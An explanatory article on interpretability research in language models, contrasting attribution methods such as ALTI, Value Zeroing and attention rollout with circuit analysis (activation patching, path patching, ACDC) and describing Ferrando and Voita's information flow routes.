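# Information flow routes and the joining of attribution with circuit analysis in European language-model research

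## What are attribution and circuit analysis, and who tried to join them?

Attribution and circuit analysis are two ways of explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Attribution assigns shares of a prediction to the words of the prompt or to the internal parts of the model. Circuit analysis is the search for a small set of connected parts that together carry out some task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Attribution was common in natural language processing (NLP) before anyone had mapped a circuit in a language model. The best-known early circuits came from an AI safety organization in California. Ferrando and Voita (2024) combined the two methods in *Information Flow Routes*. They used an attribution score to decide which connections inside a model matter for a prediction, and discarded the rest. They call the remaining graph the information flow routes.

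### From tokens to a prediction

The models studied are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most chatbots since. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it scores each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Between positions, information moves only from earlier to later. Most of the early circuit work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with an attention block of 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward block (many papers write MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Its 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks are few enough to examine one at a time.

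Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. From there on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream. Every block reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the vector that comes out at the top is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{top}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\left(\text{Attn}_l + \text{FFN}_l\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer $l$ added at that position. Both attribution and circuit analysis rely heavily on this sum, because researchers can study the size or effect of each term separately. What a head in layer 2 adds is also still in the stream when a block in layer 9 reads from it, which is why circuit researchers draw connections between layers that are far apart.

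An attention head moves information between positions. It forms a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one. It then takes a linearly transformed copy of the vector at each of these positions, multiplies each copy by its weight, and adds the results to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at one position, with no access to the others. For example, when GPT-2 small has to name a year later than 1732, the feed-forward blocks at the end of the sentence can use the "32" only after an attention head has carried it there.

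After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit, an unnormalized score, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 also applies this rescaling, called layer normalization, before every block, and it makes the arithmetic of attribution more complicated than the sum above.

### Two questions about the same sentence

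Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary". Attribution methods estimate how much that prediction drew on the earlier "Mary", each "John" and "store". They can also estimate how much each attention head contributed. Within the layers, they measure context mixing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) defines as the property that, at each layer, a token's representation can take in information from the tokens around it. The result is a set of scores, which most attribution methods can produce for any prompt.

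Circuit analysis tries to identify which parts of the model find the name and how those parts are connected. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behavior. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, look for a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task, and they emphasize edges. Edges show whether one component feeds another, which can't be learned just from knowing that both matter.

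The two practices also differ in what counts as evidence. Many attribution methods compute their scores from a run of the unmodified model. Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. Hanna and colleagues justify this extra work by pointing to probing, an older technique in which researchers train a small classifier to extract information from a model's internal vectors. Probes sometimes find information that has no bearing on the model's behavior. Attribution scores are open to a similar doubt, because the model's answer may not depend on a term even if that term is large in the sum.

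But to run the test, the circuit researcher has to decide what "disabled" means, and in practice this has meant writing a second set of prompts to compare with the first.

### The two test tasks

Two tasks come up often in this literature. One is indirect object identification (IOI), the task about Mary and John. It can be solved with a simple procedure: list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, using only names that GPT-2 represents as a single token. For the contrastive inputs, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right.

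They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, it averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since the wrong name and the rest of the vocabulary shared the remainder. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. This figure is presumably lower because the correct name had to be the model's top choice, not just score higher than the wrong name.

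The greater-than task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes a sensible ending. Hanna and colleagues generated these from 120 nouns for things that have a duration, with centuries from 11 to 17. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps common years such as 1700 in one piece. In ordinary text the model never receives "17" followed by "00", so the researchers left such years out.

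Their main metric is the total probability on end years after the start year, minus the total on the remaining years:

$$\sum_{y>\text{YY}} p_y - \sum_{y\leq \text{YY}} p_y$$

YY stands for the last two digits of the start year. The value can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. The contrastive inputs change the last two digits of the start year to 01. If a component normally makes years after 1732 more likely, on the altered sentence it will make years after 1701 more likely, including wrong answers such as 1715. Ferrando and Voita later disputed the choice of 01.

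### Activation patching, path patching and ACDC

Activation patching is the basic experiment of circuit research. One runs the model on a contrastive input and saves its internal activations. Then one runs it on the original prompt, but overwrites the activation of a single component with the saved value and lets everything downstream recompute. If the output changes a lot, the component carried something that mattered. Ferrando and Voita write the effect as

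$$f(x) - f\big(x \mid \text{do}(f^c(x) = f^c(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the contrastive one, $f$ the model's output, $f^c$ the activation of component $c$, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by force. They credit the technique to a 2020 study of gender bias in language models by Vig and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about what to put in the activation's place. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value of an earlier part as a kind of constant. To knock out a head, they instead used its average activation over the three-name prompts, which removes the particular name the head outputs but keeps the fact that it outputs a name. Others swap in the activation from a single contrastive prompt, arguing that both zeros and averages push the model into states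 it would not otherwise reach. A component that behaves identically on the original and contrastive prompts will show no effect, however much it contributes to both.

In plain patching, changing one component also changes everything that reads from it, so a large effect may be direct or may pass through several later blocks. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which sends the replacement value only along chosen paths. In the greater-than work, for example, Hanna and colleagues sent the 01-version of layer 10's feed-forward output straight to the logits while layer 11 still received the original version. Any change in the predicted years then had to come from the direct connection. To find out what layer 10's feed-forward block depends on, they patched longer paths that run through it, including those that continue through layer 11. Both teams worked backward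 from the logits, first finding the components with a strong direct effect and then looking for the components that feed them.

This takes a lot of labor. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual workflow as choosing a behavior with prompts and a metric, choosing how finely to divide the model into a graph, and then patching over and over to strip away whatever the behavior does not need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), takes over the patching. It begins with the complete graph $G$ and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, where "removing" an edge means replacing what passes along it with the value from the contrastive input. After each trial it compares the pruned graph's output with that of the full model, using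 the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $H$ is the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the candidate edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The user sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value gives a sparser graph. The user also chooses the order in which the algorithm tries the edges, and this order affected the result in one experiment.

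For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. A person still has to pick the task, write both sets of prompts and set the threshold, and Conmy and colleagues themselves report that the method is not robust and fails at some settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for both test tasks without human intervention. ACDC also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate edge needs a fresh run of the model.

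### Who worked where

The circuit researchers were a small group. The five people who did the IOI work were all at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was also at UC Berkeley. Two of them continued with related studies. Alexandre Variengien later co-wrote the greater-than study, and Arthur Conmy led the work on ACDC, with co-authors at University College London, Cambridge and the research group FAR AI. The link to European NLP was Michael Hanna of the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation at the University of Amsterdam, who did the greater-than work in a Redwood research program called REMIX.

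Hanna's colleagues in the Netherlands came from attribution research or work close to it. In March 2024, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) gave a tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, at the European conference on computational linguistics. It covered methods that exploit the structure of transformers. Hosein Mohebbi and Afra Alishahi were at Tilburg University, and Jaap Jumelet, Hanna and Willem Zuidema were in Amsterdam. Mohebbi, Alishahi and Zuidema had already worked together on the 2023 context-mixing paper. In 2024, Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle, who was also in Amsterdam, published work with Yonatan Belinkov on approximating activation patching with less computation, which is one way of bringing attribution and circuit analysis closer together.

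Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita developed information flow routes while Ferrando was an intern at Meta. He was at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, where he had worked on measures of context mixing with Gerard Gállego and Marta Costa-jussà, who also moved to Meta. Before joining FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, Voita had ties to the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. She had studied attention heads in translation models with Ivan Titov, who had posts at both. Ferrando was also an intern at Meta when he contributed to *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), which turned the method into an interactive program for inspecting a model's predictions. In the same year, he and Costa-jussà wrote a technical introduction to the field with Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen.

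Like the circuit researchers, Ferrando and Voita treated the model as a graph, started from the output, worked backward and dropped every edge that scored below a threshold $\tau$. But they scored each edge with the attribution measure that Ferrando had developed in Barcelona with Gállego and Costa-jussà, so their method needs only one run of the model and no contrastive input.

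## How can one measure what each token contributes within a layer?

The attribution measure that Ferrando and Voita used was a response to a problem with attention weights, which do not by themselves show how much each token contributes. A head multiplies each weight by a transformed copy of the source token's vector. When that copy is close to zero, the head moves very little from that token, even if the weight is large. So if a head at the end of the Mary-and-John sentence gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8, it does not follow that 80% of what the head moved came from "Mary", although many studies of the late 2010s read attention weights in this way.

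For example, a head might put a weight of 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, where the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Multiplying each vector by its weight gives lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight adds more than five times as much to the stream.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in most heads of BERT, a 2018 Google model in which information also moves from later tokens to earlier ones. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. Kevin Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these separators receive very large attention weights, but that changing the weights makes little difference to BERT's predictions of masked words. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

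Kobayashi and colleagues, most of them at Tohoku University in Japan, ran 992 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT and measured the lengths of the transformed vectors as well as the attention weights. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, which fits Clark's guess. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Common words had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights hardly differed, so the weights alone don't reveal that common words contribute less. The weights aren't always badly wrong, though, since in an average head the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean.

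### One term per head and source token

To take the vectors into account, one has to write the output of attention as a sum of separate contributions. At position $i$, head $h$ computes

$$\text{Attn}^h_i = \Big(\sum_{j} \alpha^h_{i,j}\,(x_j W^h_V + b^h_V)\Big) W^h_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at source position $j$ and $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The matrix $W^h_V$ and the constant vector $b^h_V$ turn $x_j$ into what researchers call the value vector, and $W^h_O$ converts the result back into a form the head can add to the stream. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so $W^h_O$ can move inside the brackets:

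$$\text{Attn}^h_i = \sum_{j} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x) = (xW^h_V + b^h_V)\,W^h_O$$

The attention block adds up its heads' outputs, so its output is a sum over heads and source tokens. The Mary-and-John prompt has 14 tokens, so at the last token the 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer produce 168 such terms.

The equation is exact, but it treats the attention weights as given. These weights depend on all the tokens the head can attend to, because the softmax makes them add up to one. Removing "Mary" from the prompt, for example, would raise the weights on the other words. The decomposition describes what the head moved, but it has no separate term for whatever made the head attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

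Layer normalization is harder to split up. For a vector $u$ it computes

$$\text{LN}(u) = \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so neither subtracting $\mu$ nor multiplying by $\gamma$ causes any trouble. The obstacle is $\sigma$, because the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, get around it by calculating $\sigma$ once, from the complete vector, and dividing every term by that same number. If $u = u_1 + \dots + u_m$, then

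$$\text{LN}(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{u_k - \mu(u_k)}{\sigma(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

This is also exact for the input at hand. With $\sigma(u)$ fixed, layer normalization is multiplication by a matrix, usually written $L$, plus a constant. However, fixing $\sigma(u)$ leaves out each term's effect on $\sigma$, even though a term with a very large norm would raise $\sigma$ and shrink all the others.

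In BERT, layer normalization comes after the block's output has joined the stream, so it rescales the token's own vector along with everything the heads brought in. In GPT-2 it comes before the block. Each source vector $x_j$ then has its own scale, and the token's own vector enters the sum untouched. For models of the GPT-2 type, Ferrando and Voita therefore write the stream after the attention block as

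$$x^{A}_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_j L\, W^h_{OV}$$

where $W^h_{OV}$ is the product of $W^h_V$ and $W^h_O$. They leave out the constant vectors. This seems reasonable, since a head's weights always add up to one and its constants therefore add the same vector to the stream whatever the prompt.

### Scoring a term by its length

Kobayashi's group used the Euclidean norm, or length, of each term to measure its contribution, since a longer vector usually has more effect on a sum.

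A 2020 study compared attention weights with the norms of the weighted vectors on German-to-English translation. Using a transformer trained from five different random starting points, it matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, then checked the matches against a reference set of word pairs. At the step where the model reads the English word, using the best layer for each method, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a conventional alignment program. At the step where the model produces the word, the error rates were 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for norms. Norms did better at both steps, but the reference pairs record how people match words, which may not be how the model does it.

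Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) used norms to measure how much an attention block mixes information across tokens. They split the sum at each position into the part that came from other tokens and the part that came from the token itself, including its own vector from the residual stream. They then divided the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. The result averaged 18.8% for BERT and 16.2% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, whereas attention weights alone would have given 97.1% and 95.8%. In BERT's middle and upper layers, the figure for masked words was above average, between 19% and 30%, as expected at positions where the model has to guess the word from its surroundings.

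Other researchers had noticed that they could overwrite the learned attention patterns of many heads with almost no loss in performance, which is less surprising if attention changes the stream so little. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the low percentage is misleading, because the vector a token already has in the stream is full of context from lower layers, so what counts as "the token itself" is partly other tokens. The objection is fair, but it concerns the interpretation of the percentage more than the percentage itself. Twelve blocks can together change a token a lot even if each block changes it only a little.

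### Scoring a term by its distance from the sum

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the same decomposition but reject the norm for two reasons. First, in models like BERT, the stream vectors of different tokens all point in nearly the same direction, but the transformed vectors point in much more varied directions, especially in the first layers. Two terms of equal length can thus have very different effects on the sum. Second, a few coordinates in these models take on extremely large values. The Euclidean norm squares every coordinate, so those few can determine the score.

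Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It scores a term $z$ by how close it lies to the sum $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|z - y\|_1\big)$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ stands for the Manhattan length, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Each term's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all terms, so the shares add up to one.

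A small example shows how this differs from the norm. Let $y = (4, 2)$ be the sum of $(3, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The Euclidean norms of the three terms are about 3.16, 2 and 1.41, which gives shares of 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. For ALTI, the Manhattan length of $y$ is 6, and the terms lie at Manhattan distances of 2, 4 and 6 from $y$. Subtracting these distances from 6 gives proximities of 4, 2 and 0. The table also shows how far the direction of the sum changes when each term is deleted in turn, measured by the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new sums).

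| Term | Share by Euclidean norm | Share by ALTI | Share by effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| (2, 0) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.26 |

ALTI assigns the third term, $(-1, 1)$, zero contribution because its first coordinate reduces the sum's magnitude by as much as its second increases it. Yet deleting the term changes the sum from $(4, 2)$ to $(5, 1)$, a Manhattan distance of 2. Deleting $(2, 0)$ moves the sum the same distance, but that term receives a third of the credit.

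This matters for finding circuits. If most heads at a position push the model toward "Mary" and one head pushes back, the model would be more confident without that head, so a patching experiment could well detect it. But if the head's term points against the sum, its ALTI score is zero. A term can also lose credit by overshooting. The vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(-6, 2)$ also add up to $(4, 2)$, but both lie further than 6 from it, so both have a proximity of zero and the shares are undefined. It's hard to say how often something close to this happens in a real model.

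The 2022 version adds together all the heads' terms from one source token before scoring. Ferrando and Voita score each head's term separately and then add up the shares, which lets them see which heads carried the information. This can change the result when two heads carry opposite vectors from the same token. The vectors cancel before scoring in the 2022 version, but when they are scored separately, the head that agrees with the overall sum earns a share and the other gets zero rather than a negative number, so the token receives credit even though its net contribution is zero.

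Ferrando and colleagues tested whether distances measure contributions better than norms. They combined the scores across layers to rank the input words, deleted the top-ranked words, and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. A better ranking should produce a larger drop. To make the comparison fair, they first used Euclidean distance in ALTI, as in the norm-based method. On short movie reviews, the average drop for BERT was 0.30 with distances and 0.134 with norms. Distances also produced larger drops for the other two models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and on all four datasets. Switching to Manhattan distance usually increased the drop slightly. On the same reviews, it rose from 0.30 to 0.317 for BERT and from 0.23 to 0.269 for RoBERTa.

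That is good evidence that distances work better than norms as part of the whole method. It is less direct evidence about a single layer, because every ranking in the test was produced after the layers had been combined.

### Zeroing a token's value vectors

Value Zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced, does away with the sum of terms and runs a small experiment instead. To find out how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ in some layer, Hosein Mohebbi and his co-authors set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head and compute the rest of the layer again. They then compare the new output at position $i$ with the original:

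$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output of the layer and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ the output without the values of $j$. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights don't change. Had the researchers removed the token's whole vector from the layer's input, its query and key would have changed as well, and with them the attention weights. They would no longer have been measuring the mixing that took place in the original run.

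Value Zeroing, like the decomposition, holds the attention weights constant, but it recomputes $\sigma$ because the layer normalization runs again on the altered vector. It also includes the feed-forward block, which the norm-based scores and ALTI leave out. Mohebbi's team considered that omission serious because the block contains most of the parameters in a transformer layer of this kind. Ferrando and colleagues had found that adding to ALTI the layer normalization that follows the block made practically no difference, but this result doesn't show how much the block itself matters.

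Value Zeroing counts a term that opposes the sum, because any change to the output raises the score. But the score doesn't show whether the token's term added to the sum or opposed it. It also can't measure how much a token relies on its own vector in the residual stream, because the method leaves that vector in place.

### Does Value Zeroing find the right word?

Nobody knows the true contribution of each token, so the team chose sentences in which only one word determines the answer. They took five sets of examples from BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "do" is masked and the model must choose between "do" and "does", which depends only on "pictures". The other sets dealt with pairs such as "these" and "this" or "themselves" and "herself". The team used half of the 4,276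 examples for testing and half for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular task. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after it. A model this accurate must be using the decisive word somewhere, so a good measure of token contribution should give that word a high score.

The team first measured how much of each method's score fell on the decisive word. Value Zeroing put more on it than the other context-mixing methods in every layer of BERT, and it also did best in the similar models RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Norms of the attention terms did much better than the weights, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers included the residual stream and layer normalization. ALTI also did poorly in single layers.

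## How do contributions within layers add up to an explanation of a prediction?

A single-layer score measures how much one position contributes to another in that layer. In the upper layers, however, the vector at the second "John" also contains information from earlier words, so a head that reads from it receives that information too. Explaining a prediction in terms of the prompt therefore requires tracing the information back through the layers below.

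### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema, both at the University of Amsterdam, average a layer's attention weights over its heads. This gives a matrix $W$ in which row $i$ lists how position $i$ divides its attention. Each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result to make every row add up to one:

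$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

They read each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much passes along a path through several layers, they multiply the proportions along it, and to find how much of an input token reaches a given position, they add up all the paths between the two. Multiplying the layers' matrices does both at once:

$$R = A^{L} \cdot A^{L-1} \cdots A^{1}$$

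Take a model with two layers and two tokens, in which the first position can attend only to itself. Suppose the second position gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.6 in layer 2. Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}$$

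The second row shows that 58% of the final vector at position 2 comes from the first token. Of this, 0.30 comes directly from position 1 in layer 2. The other 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4) is what position 2 took from the first token in layer 1 and kept in layer 2. The first token therefore supplies more than half overall despite supplying less than half in each layer, and in this example further layers could only increase its share. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favors early tokens in any model where information moves only forward, though their own tests used models without that restriction.

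They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. To get an independent measure of importance, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The result didn't carry over well to DistilBERT on movie reviews, where they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input vector. The correlation there was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

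Rollout is still used, however. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models, with the caveat that "information flow" refers to what the matrix product encodes rather than how the model's internal vectors develop.

### ALTI's scores in the same product

Ferrando and colleagues kept the product and replaced each $A$ with a matrix $C$ of ALTI shares. The residual stream no longer gets a fixed share of one half, because a token's own vector is part of one of the terms that ALTI scores. For classification, they read the importance of each word from the product's row for BERT's special first token, whose final vector goes to the classifier.

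In the deletion test on short movie reviews, the average drop for BERT was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with integrated gradients and 0.074 with the original rollout. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method in this test, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. A second test kept only the top-ranked words, so a smaller drop was better. The drop was 0.044 for ALTI and 0.073 for the best gradient method. ALTI's rankings also agreed more closely across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values.

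ALTI's lead over gradients was smaller in a later comparison by another group. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's mask token, which was used in BERT's training, instead of deleting them. ALTI produced a larger drop than integrated gradients on movie reviews (0.416 against 0.340) and hate speech (0.469 against 0.445), but a smaller drop on the two tasks that involve a pair of texts. When the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was 0.515 for ALTI and 0.579 for integrated gradients. ALTI clearly improves on rollout, but whether it beats gradients depends on the task.

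### Detecting hallucinated translations

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder draws on both the source and the tokens it has already written. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, adapted ALTI to separate the contributions of these two inputs and called the result ALTI+.

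The decoder reads the source through a cross-attention block, whose output is a sum of terms from the encoder's positions plus one term for the vector the decoder already had. ALTI+ scores these terms, then divides the decoder vector's share among the words written so far. It traces the encoder's shares back to the source words with the encoder's own matrix product. For each new word, adding up the contributions of all the source words gives the source's total share as a percentage. The researchers found that when the decoder attended to the source's final punctuation mark or end marker, it was mostly relying on its own earlier words. This resembles what Clark's group suspected about BERT's separators.

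Hallucinated translations have little or nothing to do with the source, so their source percentage should be low. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using 3,415 German-to-English translations. Other researchers had picked these from 1.8 million translations because automatic methods flagged them as suspicious, and professional annotators had identified 323 as hallucinations. The best earlier detector that used only the translation model was the average log-probability the model gave to its own output.

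ALTI+ was far better than log-probability at detecting translations with no connection to the source. With the threshold set to catch 90% of them, 67.4% of the translations ALTI+ flagged were real cases, compared with 31.0% for log-probability. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences, reached 70.3%. When partial hallucinations were also counted, the figures were 12.5% for ALTI+ and 13.9% for log-probability. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole translation hides a hallucination confined to a few words. All of these percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer than in a collection of suspicious cases.

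ALTI is also biased by a word's position in the sentence. *HalOmi* (2023), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, notes that ALTI tends to flag words near the end of a translation, while log-probability tends to flag words near the beginning. A likely reason is that the decoder has more of its own text to draw on as the translation gets longer.

This is some of the best evidence that the matrix product measures something real, because the annotators' judgments were independent of attribution. But the test uses only the source's total contribution, so it would not detect errors in how that total is divided among individual words.

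### From mixing to logits

The product of ALTI matrices describes what went into the final vector, but not which parts of that vector favor one output over another. A sentiment classifier's "positive" and "negative" outputs therefore get the same explanation. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout has the same limitation.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, removed it by combining ALTI with the residual stream. Because the final vector is a sum, one can multiply each term separately by $U_w$, the output matrix's column for a word $w$, and see how many logits the term adds or takes away. Circuit researchers call this direct logit attribution. Without the constants and the final layer normalization, the logit at position $t$ is

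$$\text{logit}_w = x^0_t U_w + \sum_l \text{FFN}^l_t\, U_w + \sum_l \sum_{j \le t} T^l_{t,j}\, U_w$$

where $T^l_{t,j}$ is everything that the heads of layer $l$ bring from position $j$ to position $t$.

The simplest explanation adds up the logits that came from position $j$ in all layers and credits them to token $j$, as if each position still held only its own token. The paper calls this version Logit. The other version, ALTI-Logit, divides each amount among the input tokens according to their shares in position $j$ at that stage:

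$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_{j \le t} \big(T^l_{t,j}\, U_w\big)\, m^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

Here $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ just before layer $l$, taken from the product of the ALTI matrices up to that point.

In the two-token model, suppose the ALTI shares match the numbers used above. In layer 2, position 1 adds 2 logits to some word and position 2 subtracts 1. Position 1 holds only the first token, so that token is credited with the full 2. Position 2 is 40% first token and 60% second token, so its −1 splits into −0.4 for the first and −0.6 for the second. For this layer, the first token's total is 1.6 and the second token's is −0.6.

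Many words in a prompt raise the logits of all plausible continuations. To explain why a model chose $w$ over some alternative $f$, the paper subtracts one score from the other:

$$\Delta_{(w-f) \leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w \leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f \leftarrow s}$$

Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced contrastive explanations of this kind in 2022, using gradients and word deletion. After "A report about the Impressionists", for instance, GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have". ALTI-Logit traces this preference to "report", the word that determines the verb's form, while the gradient and deletion methods point to other words.

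### How well did ALTI-Logit find the decisive word?

The researchers tested GPT-2 in three sizes, Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters, and two versions of the multilingual model BLOOM. They used nine sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP, the IOI sentences, and a collection of natural sentences in which a noun of the wrong number stands between the subject and its verb. In each sentence a rule identified the decisive earlier word. A method scored 1 if it ranked that word first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and the researchers averaged these values. Some of the results for GPT-2 small were:

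| Test set | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Word deletion | Gradient norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Person or thing after a passive verb | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| "even" with "ever" or "also" | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Verb form, decisive word 4 tokens back | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
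| Verb form, decisive word 16 tokens back | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

On average, the paper's two methods align better with the linguistic evidence than the older ones, though not as consistently as the paper concludes. Gradients did better on two of the BLiMP sets, and ALTI-Logit fell below random guessing on sentences with "even". Tracing the mixture helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction. When the word came directly before the prediction, Logit did better, presumably because there was little mixing to account for and the shares only spread the credit over other words.

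The perfect score on IOI means that the correct name always ranked first among the words that favored it over the other name. One would expect this if late heads simply copy the name, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The harder part of the task is determining which name to copy. The repeated name can influence this through the attention weights, which ALTI-Logit treats as given.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, repeated the verb test in Berlin and found a mistake in the original answer key, which always marked the first subject in the sentence, even when the verb belonged to a later one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small from roughly 0.60 in the earlier paper to 0.81 on a set of about 29,000 sentences.

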